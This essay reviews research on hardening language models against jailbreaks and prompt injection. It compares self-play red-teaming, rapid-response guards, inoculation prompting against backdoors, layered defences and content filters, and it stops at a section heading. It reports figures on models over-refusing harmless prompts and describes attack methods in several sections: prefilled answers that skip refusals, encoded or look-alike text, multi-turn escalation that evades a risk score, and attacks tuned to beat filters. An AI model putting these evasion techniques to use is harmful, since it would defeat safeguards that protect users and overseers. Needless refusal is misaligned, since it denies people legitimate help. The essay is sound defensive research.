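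The developer then trains the model to answer the successful attacks safely. If that were the only goal, the model could meet it by refusing everything, so the training also has to reward it for answering harmless prompts. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, can make the model refuse far too many harmless prompts. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, it lowered jailbreak success on Llama 3.1 8B from 67.5% to 13.8% on one benchmark. But the model also went from answering 92.4% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous to answering 0.4%.

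A model can also learn a refusal that depends entirely on the first words of its answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that ordinary tests do not reveal this, because a model that always starts by refusing passes them. But some attackers can skip the refusal by writing the first words of the answer themselves, and the model may then continue with the harmful text. The paper proposes training the model on its own outputs under attack to teach it to correct an unsafe answer that is already under way.

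Finally, the developer repeats the process with the changed model, so that the next attacks target the remaining weaknesses. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a system that also stores its failures and returns to them, using a rule that balances known hard cases against rarely tried ones. According to the paper, the variety of attacks still depends on the initial harmful goals and the inventiveness of the base model. More rounds of training will not necessarily produce kinds of attack beyond the attacking model's original range.

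### Self-RedTeam: one model on both sides

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as both attacker and defender, so every improvement in the defence immediately changes what the attacker has to beat.

The game starts from 26,000 prompts. Half are harmful requests, and half are harmless ones in a similar form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files instead of one that deletes government files. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, trying to make harmful requests stealthier and harmless ones look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The rest go to the defender unchanged. Both roles write out their reasoning before they act, and neither sees the other's. WildGuard, an open guard model, then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

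These three verdicts set the reward. The amount at stake is h for harmfulness and f for refusing at the right time. The defender receives the rewards below, and the attacker receives the negative of each.

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that is not a refusal | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f |
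| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |

The attacker can therefore also win by provoking a refusal of a harmless prompt, which discourages the defender from refusing everything. Both roles get a further reward for following the required format. The attacker gets another for preserving the intent of the original prompt, so that the defender keeps seeing a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers calculated a separate average for each role, which they found critical because the same weights have to learn from opposite rewards.

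The table gives a vague reply to a harmless question the same reward as a useful one, h + f. To preserve quality, the researchers mixed in 30,000 ordinary exchanges with answers the model had written before training.

They also support the design with a theorem. The idealised game is

min_A max_D E[R(prompt, answer)]

where the attacker A chooses prompts that make the expected safety reward R low, and the defender D chooses answers that make it high. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is short. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two sides could not have been at an equilibrium.

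Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" here also means safe according to the reward model. The proof relies on the defender being free to refuse every prompt. To connect the theorem with the system they built, the researchers restrict the defender to strategies that do not refuse harmless prompts, and they claim that the theorem still applies word for word. But this restriction rules out refusing every prompt, so the proof no longer works as written. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts could repair it, but this would assume that such a defender exists, and whether training can produce one is the question at issue.

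### What the training changed

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had been modified to remove the refusals learned in safety training. The table gives results before and after training. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks built from tactics that people have used in real chats. The HarmBench column covers 1,500 attacks that the benchmark's developers generated against older models. The third column of results shows how often the model answered harmless prompts written to look harmful. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to GPT-4o's, with a correction for length.

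| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
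| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

The improvement is substantial, but smaller than the paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, suggests. That figure matches a result on plain harmful requests, where Llama's rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On jailbreaks, the four models with existing safety training improved by 33% to 68%. WildJailbreak is also a fairly familiar test, because it supplied the prompts that training started from. And each model answered each prompt only once, with randomness turned off, whereas a real attacker can try again.

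Three further tests used attackers that adapt to the model. PAIR has a language model rewrite its prompt after each failure. AutoDAN generates readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. X-Teaming plans a conversation that approaches the goal over several turns. On Qwen2.5 14B, training lowered PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%, but X-Teaming's only from 76% to 66%. On the 7B model, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of four goals out of 50. X-Teaming's rate probably fell proportionally less because the training game consists of one prompt and one answer, so the defender is never trained against a request that builds up gradually. None of the three attackers was designed specifically to defeat Self-RedTeam.

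For comparison, the researchers also trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts instead of against a live attacker, with the same ordinary exchanges mixed in. On WildJailbreak, attacks on the 14B model succeeded 74.2% of the time before any of this training, 50.5% after training on fixed prompts, and 37.2% after self-play. Fixed prompts alone achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction. On HarmBench, self-play had a small advantage on the 14B model, with attacks succeeding 6.4% of the time against 8.4% for fixed prompts. It did slightly worse than fixed prompts on the 7B model and on Llama with its safety training intact, by 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points. A live attacker seems to help most with attacks that resemble its own.

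Without the ordinary exchanges, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, roughly in line with the extra examples it generates. The whole procedure still takes little computing by the standards of the field, at two to four hours on four graphics processors.

Training harmed the models' ordinary abilities more than is apparent from the AlpacaEval scores. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length, the three Qwen models and the ordinary Llama lost between 5.9 and 8.5 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than half a point. Training on fixed prompts lowered IFEval scores by about as much, so the drop is not due to self-play.

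Leaving out the private reasoning looks like the better tradeoff for the 14B model. A version trained by self-play without this reasoning or ordinary exchanges lost only half a point on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval win rate at 37.7%. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 30.8% of the time, less often than against the recommended version. With private reasoning but no ordinary exchanges, the attack success rate was 27.2%, but the win rate fell to 21.0%.

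On Llama, leaving out private reasoning cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 2.4%, but the model answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts written to look harmful. This version would have seemed the best if judged by attack success rate alone.

WildGuard was the judge in training and also scored several of the benchmarks, but the safety gains probably don't come only from the models learning to produce responses that WildGuard rates as safe. Attack success also fell on PAIR and AutoDAN, which HarmBench's own classifier scored, and on X-Teaming, which GPT-4o scored. When the researchers trained the 7B model with a different guard as judge and scored it with WildGuard, most safety results improved slightly. These results don't rule out blind spots that the judges share.

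### GPT-Red: a separate attacker at large scale

The newest comparable result, from OpenAI, mainly concerns prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI trained an attacker because models overfit to limited collections of recorded attacks and stay vulnerable to adaptive attackers. Tests of many published defences have confirmed this vulnerability. Google DeepMind has also trained Gemini on automatically generated injections.

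In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching files or writing code. The attacker may change one piece of outside text that the defender reads, such as a single search result, but not the user's instructions. Before submitting its final text, the attacker can try drafts on the defender and see how it responds. This is more efficient than making the same number of independent attempts, because each draft can build on the last. The attacker gets no reward if an automatic check finds that it broke the rules. The defender is rewarded only if it both resists the attack and completes the original task, so it gains nothing by abandoning a task whenever a text looks suspicious.

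Self-RedTeam's attacker trains against only one opponent, the current version of the same model. In Wallace and colleagues' early experiments, attackers with a single opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one trial with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. Attackers trained against fixed defenders became good at beating those defenders but worse at beating others.

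The best evidence that self-play itself helps comes from a controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model. OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, the same fixed model that could also test its drafts, and an attacker that learned along with the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests outside the training set.

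OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To make the test harder than the training, it sorted the attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept whole sets of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding, in which a model works on software with little supervision. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though OpenAI notes that grading errors keep some scores below 100% for any model. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded.

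GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The whole difference can't be credited to GPT-Red, because the two models are several versions apart and OpenAI changed much else between them. OpenAI had also been using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, so no recent model in the series is a clean comparison.

The attacker that succeeded less than 4% of the time in the test was the one whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on, although the scenarios were new. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the same competition, but people wrote those attacks in 2025 against older models and had no chance to adjust them to GPT-5.6.

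Wallace and colleagues say they measure over-refusal, but their main text gives no figure for it. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so its results should not be assumed to apply to requests for weapons or malware. OpenAI ran the competition test without the other protections that surround its products, so the figure of less than 4% describes the model alone. There is no matching figure for how many of the remaining attacks a detector would catch.

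### Multiplying a few observed jailbreaks

Self-play is limited to attacks that the attacking model can generate. *Rapid Response* (2024) introduced a method that starts from real jailbreaks instead. Once someone notices that a jailbreak has got past the defences, a language model writes many variations on the few examples seen, and the developer trains a guard model on them in the hope that it will recognise the whole family of attacks.

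This method changes the guard, not the protected model, so it is related to self-inoculation but isn't an example of it. In the original tests, it substantially lowered the success rate of jailbreaks, whether or not they resembled the observed examples, and modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Its ability to recognise new attempts from only a few examples depended a good deal on the quality of the variations.

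Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic now uses the method in safeguards for its more dangerous models and that OpenAI has proposed something similar. They also rebuilt it with a newer guard model, Llama Guard 4. Starting with 900 jailbreaks from three attack methods, they generated about 3,000 training examples and added the same number of harmless chats. They trained the guard until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples from each method. It then flagged almost none of the harmless exam questions they used to test for false alarms. The 90% figure doesn't show how well the guard would handle a new kind of attack, because the held-out jailbreaks came from the same three methods as the training examples.

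Huang and colleagues also showed that attackers can feed such a loop poisoned examples that make the guard less reliable.

Rapid response starts only after someone notices a jailbreak, so it always leaves a gap between the first successful use and the update. Self-play can in principle find a weakness before any outsider does. Because rapid response draws on attacks from real users and self-play on attacks from a model, their failures might be less alike. None of these experiments tested them together.

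### Inoculation prompting is a different method

The word "inoculation" has another meaning in research on language models. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use it for a method of stopping a model from learning an unwanted trait from its training data. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds instructions to show the trait to the training examples. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the instructions, and the trait mostly does not appear.

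In their simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. But when every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors in predicting the next token. Without the instruction, the model predicts the Spanish answers badly, and one way to improve is to become more likely to write Spanish everywhere. The instruction already makes Spanish likely in these answers, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

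The same idea worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code, with an unusual token in the prompts for the insecure ones. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the token appeared and normal answers when it did not. When the researchers added an instruction to the training data that said the assistant is malicious only when the prompt contains an unusual token, the trigger had much less effect. The instruction did not have to name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples, but instructions that mentioned only malice or only unusual behaviour were much less effective.

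A later paper, *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), confirms part of this explanation and complicates the rest. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on malicious answers and had another model score the result for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without protection and 31.6 with inoculation prompts. Replacing the prompts with random sentences left 97% of the trait intact, so the model was not simply learning to misbehave whenever extra text was present. Inoculation prompts also reduced the model's prediction errors on the malicious data, as the surprise explanation predicts.

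Grant and colleagues compared inoculation prompts with preventative steering, in which the developer adds a vector for the trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. At matched strength, steering protected about as well, with a score of 33.3, but it could increase the prediction errors. Lower prediction errors therefore can't explain why both methods work. The researchers also examined the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. Ordinary training on the malicious data pushed the activations further towards the trait. Steering reversed this push, while inoculation prompts brought it close to zero. Inoculation prompts still worked when the researchers removed that part of the gradient, so something else must contribute to their effect.

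Both methods could also block harmless learning. When the malicious answers were written in capital letters, settings strong enough to block nearly all of the trait stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

None of these results is evidence that inoculation prompting makes a model resist jailbreaks. The backdoor experiment tests whether a trigger still works after an attacker plants it in the training data, not whether someone can find a new prompt that makes the finished model misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions can still bring out the malicious behaviour after inoculation, even "You write insecure code", which does not ask for malice and which they had not used in training.

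A jailbreak also usually draws on knowledge and abilities that the model already has, and inoculation prompting does little about those. Grant and colleagues further trained a model that already had the malicious trait on malicious data. Inoculation prompts lowered its trait score by only 0.7 points compared with unprotected training, while preventative steering lowered it by 61. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better than the three used in that test, but it still lowered the score by less than 5 points on a model with a milder form of the trait.

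## Training and detection in one system

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without a detector, and Liu and colleagues tested their self-trained models the same way. To find out how much a detector would add, researchers need to measure the same attacks under four conditions: no added defence, the training alone, the detector alone, and both together. Such figures are rare. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers of defence, but nobody says how much protection each layer adds.

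The independence prediction needs a small adjustment here, because many attacks fail even against a model with no added defence. Write s0 for the attack success rate with neither defence, sT with the training alone and sD with the detector alone. The training lets through a share sT/s0 of the attacks that used to work, and the detector lets through sD/s0. If the two fail independently,

predicted success with both = sT × sD / s0

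With the same adjustment, adding the separate reductions gives a floor of sT + sD − s0. If neither defence makes new attacks succeed, a result below this floor means that the defences together stop attacks that neither stops alone.

### A four-layer stack on a small open model

Thornton (2026), in *TRYLOCK*, combined four defences on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and reported that the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%. The classifier in *TRYLOCK* reads the prompt, and in the full system it blocks nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, repeat Thornton's result but wrongly describe the classifier as checking outputs.

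The four layers work as follows.

- Canonicalisation puts the prompt into a standard form. It replaces Greek and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and it decodes text hidden in schemes such as Base64.
- Safety training uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The model sees each attack with a refusal and a harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.
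- Activation steering changes the model's activations while it writes. Thornton put "You must refuse the following request" in front of 100 attacks and averaged the resulting change in activations at eight layers. This gives a vector v for each layer, and the system replaces the activations h with h + α·v, where α sets the strength.
- A classifier with 3 billion parameters labels each prompt as safe, suspicious or an attack, and sets α to 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 accordingly.

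The 2,349 training examples came from public benchmarks, online forums and variations written by Claude. This is training on a fixed collection of attacks, not self-inoculation, because no program generated the examples by attacking Mistral. Thornton tested the system on 249 attacks and 50 harmless prompts that look suspicious, all from the same collection.

| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
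|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 34% |
| Training | 39.8% | 44% |
| Classifier | 28.1% | 52% |
| Steering (α = 2) | 22.5% | 58% |
| Training and classifier | 24.1% | 46% |
| Training and steering (α = 2) | 8.0% | 60% |
| Training, with steering set by the classifier | 8.0% | 48% |
| All four | 5.6% | 48% |

Training and the classifier are the only pair here that combines training with detection. If the two worked independently, the attack success rate with both would be 39.8 × 28.1 / 46.5 = 24.1%, which is exactly the reported result. The classifier stopped 46 of the 116 attacks that succeeded against the original model and 39 of the 99 that succeeded against the trained model. That is about 40% in both cases, although the classifier had learned from the same 2,349 examples as the trained model.

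The exact match is weaker evidence for independence than it appears. The training stopped only 17 attacks, so it could hardly have changed the mix of attacks that reached the classifier. The result would have been 28.1% with complete overlap and 21.4% with no overlap, a difference of 17 attacks.

Training and steering together did far better than predicted. Only 8.0% of attacks succeeded, or about 20, compared with 19.3% predicted by independence and a floor of 15.8%, or 39 attacks. Steering must therefore have worked better on the trained model than on the original. A likely reason is that Thornton computed the steering vectors from the trained model's activations and chose α = 2 as the best strength for that model. The steering-only version applied steering to the original model, which it may have suited less well. If so, the result reflects how well one defence was tuned to the other,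 and it would not carry over to a detector added to a trained model.

Steering also contributed much more than training, but this ranking may not hold elsewhere. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO with several kinds of steering trained on the same data. DPO gave the strongest control overall and kept improving with more examples, while two of the steering methods improved little. A third steering method matched or beat DPO in some tests with few, high-quality examples. However, DPO's protection could wear off when the developer later fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

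### What each layer adds

Thornton credits steering with blocking 89 attacks that no other layer blocked, training with 12 and canonicalisation with 10. He reports that steering mainly catches encoded and unfamiliar attacks, while training mainly catches direct requests and role-play. But the counts can't be right. Steering is listed as blocking 79 attacks that another layer also blocked, yet training and canonicalisation share only 45 and 13 attacks with other layers, so steering could share at most 58.

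The success rates are a better guide, and they show how much a defence's value depends on those already in place. Adding steering to the trained model stopped about 80% of the attacks that still worked. Adding training to the steered model stopped about 64%, but adding it to the classifier stopped only 14%.

The full system uses the classifier to reduce false refusals by steering gently when a prompt looks safe. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 60% to 48%, or by 6 prompts out of 50, with no change in the attack success rate. The classifier was not very accurate. It labelled 45 of the 249 attacks as safe, and 17.8% of those succeeded, compared with 5.3% of the 152 it labelled as attacks.

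That last figure conflicts with another of Thornton's results. In a test of fixed steering strengths, no attack succeeded at α = 2.5. The full system applied the same strength to the 152 attacks, and about eight succeeded. Thornton turned off randomness in the model's choice of words, so the same prompts at the same strength should have produced the same answers.

The final step, from 8.0% to 5.6%, comes from canonicalisation and is the least reliable. Thornton examined 24 attacks that still worked, built this layer to stop them, and tested it on the same attacks. Ten of the 24 stopped working, seven of which used look-alike letters or similar encodings. A new set of attacks might well show a smaller benefit. The 8.0% figure also doesn't match the attack count, since 24 of 249 attacks is 9.6%, while 24 of all 299 prompts, including the harmless ones, is 8.0%.

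Canonicalisation did less for attacks spread over several turns, and the arithmetic shows why. The layer keeps a running risk score,

R_t = 0.7·R_(t−1) + r_t

where r_t is 0 for a turn labelled safe, 0.5 for a suspicious one and 1 for an attack. It treats the conversation as an attack when the score passes 1.5. Five suspicious turns in a row bring the score only to 1.39, and it takes seven to pass the threshold. If the attacker keeps the early turns harmless enough to look safe, the score stays at zero until the harmful request arrives. Of six such attacks that had worked, four still did.

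Thornton also tested the trained and steered model on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests. Attack success fell from 52% to 44% with training, and to 11% when steering was added, which suggests that the main gain isn't specific to one test set. Thornton describes JailbreakBench as unused during development, yet lists 75 of its jailbreaks among the sources of the training collection. Thornton didn't try attacks adapted to the defences in either test, despite assuming an attacker who knows the defences exist and can make unlimited attempts.

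### Steering that made the model less safe

Steering at α = 1 raised the attack success rate against the trained model from 39.8% to 59.4%, which is higher than the rate against the original model with no defence.

| Steering strength on the trained model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8% | 44% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 26% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 98% |
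| 3 | 0% | 100% |

Refusals of harmless prompts also dropped at α = 1, to below the original model's 34%. The model had apparently become more willing to answer everything. Thornton suggests that a weak push disturbs the refusals learned in training but isn't strong enough to produce refusals of its own. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't test the mechanism directly. At high α, the model gets perfect scores because it refuses almost everything.

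*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar effect with a different method, which trains the model to change its internal representations. On Mistral 7B, changing layers just before the middle made the model unusable. Changing later layers led to few false refusals but many successful attacks, because the model complied more with every kind of request. In both cases, a defence that acts inside the model could undo existing protection, which a detector that can only block cannot do.

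### Gemini with and without a warning

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports four measurements for a much larger model and a stronger attacker. The researchers tested Gemini against prompt injections planted in text it retrieves, such as emails. These injections ask Gemini to send the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number. The success rate is the share of conversations in which a single planted text works, reported for the best text each attack found.

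DeepMind used three main attacks. TAP has a language model propose and refine many versions of the planted text. Actor-Critic also refines readable text, guided by a score. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens. DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks of all three kinds and then attacked the new model afresh.

| Task and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, trained on attacks |
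|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The drop averages 47 percentage points but ranges from 5 to 99. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the protection carries over to a new tool. It carried over against Beam Search but hardly at all against TAP.

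Planted texts made for Gemini 2.0, when tried on tools outside the training data, succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Without the fresh attacks, the researchers would have judged Gemini 2.5 much more robust than it was.

The combined test added a defence called Warning, an instruction placed after the retrieved text that tells the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar task, the warning cut TAP's success rate from 100% to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and from 94.6% to 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Independence predicts a rate of 94.6 × 10.8 / 100 = 10.2% for Gemini 2.5 with the warning, so the combination did better than expected. The warning cut success by a factor of 9 on the old model and 15 on the new one, but the drops in percentage points were almost equal, at 89.2 and 88.4.

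The table sets this pair beside Thornton's two.

| Pair | Neither | Training only | Other defence only | Both | Independence prediction | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton: training and classifier | 46.5% | 39.8% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 21.4% |
| Thornton: training and steering | 46.5% | 39.8% | 22.5% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| Shi and colleagues: training and warning | 100% | 94.6% | 10.8% | 6.2% | 10.2% | 5.4% |

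The cause of the extra benefit in Gemini is unclear. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0, and a more capable model may be better at obeying a warning. In earlier tests, a defence that added examples of attacks to the prompt cut the Actor-Critic attack's success rate by 83.6 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro but by only 8.6 on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The two defences were also linked in development, because DeepMind used the warning to generate the safe answers on which it trained Gemini 2.5. The result suggests that the warning was still useful after this training, even though the model had already learned to behave as if warned. The training may have taught the model how to act on such a warning.

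The attacker may also have found different planted texts for each version of the system, so the four figures may not describe one fixed set of attacks. This could matter, because against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, TAP succeeded 1.2% of the time with texts made for the undefended model and 10.8% of the time with texts made for the defended one. Shi and colleagues don't report how many queries the attack on the combination used.

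Most importantly, the warning is an instruction, not a detector. The researchers also tested a detector that looked even better than the warning. It is a separate model that compares Gemini's proposed action with the user's request and never sees the retrieved text. With this detector around Gemini 2.0, TAP succeeded 3.0% of the time. But the researchers did not try it around Gemini 2.5, so the fourth measurement, training plus detection, is missing. They also caution that the warning and the detectors probably overfit to their simple test, in which an attacker only needs the model to take one extra action.

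### How training changes what a detector must catch

A detector's catch rate depends on which attacks reach it. If training has removed the attacks that were easiest to detect, the detector will catch a smaller share of those that still work.

DeepMind also tested a filter that blocks text with unusually high perplexity. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a false alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 75% of Beam Search's planted texts and none from TAP or Actor-Critic, which write ordinary sentences. We can make a rough calculation from the Gemini results if we assume that the three attacks are equally common in the email task and that the filter would have the same catch rates on the later models.

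| Model | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Share of successful attacks the filter stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 80.3% | 61.6% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.9% | 31.8% | 3% |

If the two defences failed independently overall, 25.2% of attacks would get past both, but the calculation gives 31.8%. The filter still detects random tokens as well as before, but training already stops nearly all the attacks that contain them, so the filter adds little. This gap appears even though the calculation treats the defences' failures as independent within each kind of attack.

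The filter would probably do even less against a determined attacker, because an attacker who can generate many texts needs only one that gets through. On Gemini 2.0, the best Beam Search text still worked 97.8% of the time with the filter in place.

Selection can also help the detector. If training had instead removed most of the attacks in ordinary sentences, more of the remaining attacks would contain random tokens, and the filter would stop a larger share of them. The effect depends on whether training and the detector stop the same attacks. A developer choosing a detector for a trained model should therefore test it on attacks that beat that model, since a high catch rate on a general collection may come mostly from attacks the model would refuse anyway.

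Thornton's data suggest that this happens even with a model's ordinary safety training. The classifier labelled 152 of the 249 test prompts (61%) as attacks. If it blocked exactly those prompts when used alone, which fits the reported rates, it flagged 106 of the 133 attacks that the original model resisted (80%), but only 46 of the 116 that succeeded (40%). Direct requests probably account for part of the gap, because Mistral resisted them best and the classifier recognised them most often.

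Attackers who rewrite their prompts add a second effect. If the model refuses the obvious versions, a program such as TAP keeps searching until it finds a less obvious one. The detector then receives prompts that the program would not have produced against a model that was easier to break. Testing with a fixed list of attacks can show selection but not this change in the attacker's behaviour.

### Six filters around seven models

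A larger study provides some evidence on both effects, although it does not compare any model before and after training on attacks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten jailbreak methods and six filters. They attacked five open models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters) as well as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but did not run every method on every model. The test set had 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Five of the filters could check both the prompt and the answer. The sixth, GradSafe, checks only the prompt, using the gradients that the prompt produces in a language model.

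The table gives each filter's results on plain requests, then the share of jailbreak attempts against Qwen2.5 that it missed. This share is a range, from the jailbreak method the filter handled best to the one it handled worst.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Jailbreak attempts missed, by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% | 0–56% |
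| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0–24% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0–3% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0–66% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 2–100% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 0–3% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tried. This conclusion is almost trivial as stated, because one of the filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request in the test.

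Without PromptGuard, the main evidence for the claim is o3, which caught nearly everything but flagged 14% of the harmless requests and took about seven seconds per exchange. The harmless requests, such as one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower. But the filter would still often flag legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

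"At least one filter" also describes the best result after the fact, but a company has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming. CodeChameleon, for example, hides the request in a decryption puzzle written as code. On Qwen2.5, o3 missed none of these attempts, Llama Guard missed 20%, OpenAI's moderation tool missed 56% and GradSafe missed all of them. Running the five usable filters as a parallel stack would mean refusing between 14% and 43% of these harmless requests, depending on how far the false alarms overlap.

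The researchers also observe that Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 resist most attacks, and that a larger share of attempts against them pass the filters. They infer that the jailbreaks that succeed against these models are stealthier. That would be the selection effect, but the pass rate is poor evidence for it because it includes attempts that the model refused, and a filter is right to let a harmless refusal through.

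For attacks such as PAIR and TAP, which adapt their prompts to the model, a fairer comparison is how often a filter flagged the prompts themselves. Llama Guard flagged 67% to 75% of PAIR's prompts for the two Llama models and 77% to 87% for the other three open models. For TAP, the ranges were 71% to 82% and 83% to 87%. OpenAI's moderation tool also flagged fewer prompts on average for the Llama models. This fits the idea that a harder-to-break model pushes the attacker towards subtler prompts.

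GPT-4o fits the pattern less well. PAIR succeeded against it 54% of the time, far more often than against either Llama model, yet Llama Guard flagged only 38% of the prompts. Other things besides resistance to attack must therefore affect how detectable the prompts are. The figures also call for some caution, because a few are impossible as printed. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard is listed as flagging 92% of prompts and letting 21% of attempts through.

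For Mistral, Xin and colleagues recorded whether each attack succeeded and whether each filter flagged its prompt. For some attacks, the pattern was reversed. DrAttack splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces that the model reassembles. It succeeded in 67% of attempts, and Llama Guard missed 34% of its prompts. If success and evasion were independent, 23% of attempts would have both succeeded and escaped the filter, but only 15% did. The filter caught 78% of the prompts that worked and 42% of those that failed.

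Mistral's weak safety training probably explains this. If a model rarely refuses, many attacks fail because the disguise has garbled the request, which also makes the request hard for the filter to recognise. The attacks that work are the clearer ones. If a model refuses often, clear requests are the first to fail, and the filter is left with the less clear ones. The same filter can therefore look better or worse than independence predicts, depending on why attacks on the model fail.

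The researchers also used Mistral as the target when they let TAP adapt to a filter. Without a filter, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced this to 28.4% when the attack ignored the filter. When TAP kept revising its prompt until the answer also got past the filter, success rose to 88.3%, and the attack needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. The filter therefore reduced success by 9 percentage points when TAP adapted to it, compared with 69 when it didn't.

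## Fifteen defences combined across stages

Luo and Han's study, CASCADE, tested larger groups of defences, measuring 29 combinations of guards and prompt changes against jailbreaks. Most of these are parallel stacks, despite the study's name. The output guards receive only what the input guards let through, so they can't overturn a block as the second stage of a detection cascade can.

The study leaves out training because training usually requires access to a model's weights and a lot of computing power. Its results therefore show how detectors and prompt changes combine with each other, but not how either combines with self-inoculation.

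### Choosing the attacks and defences

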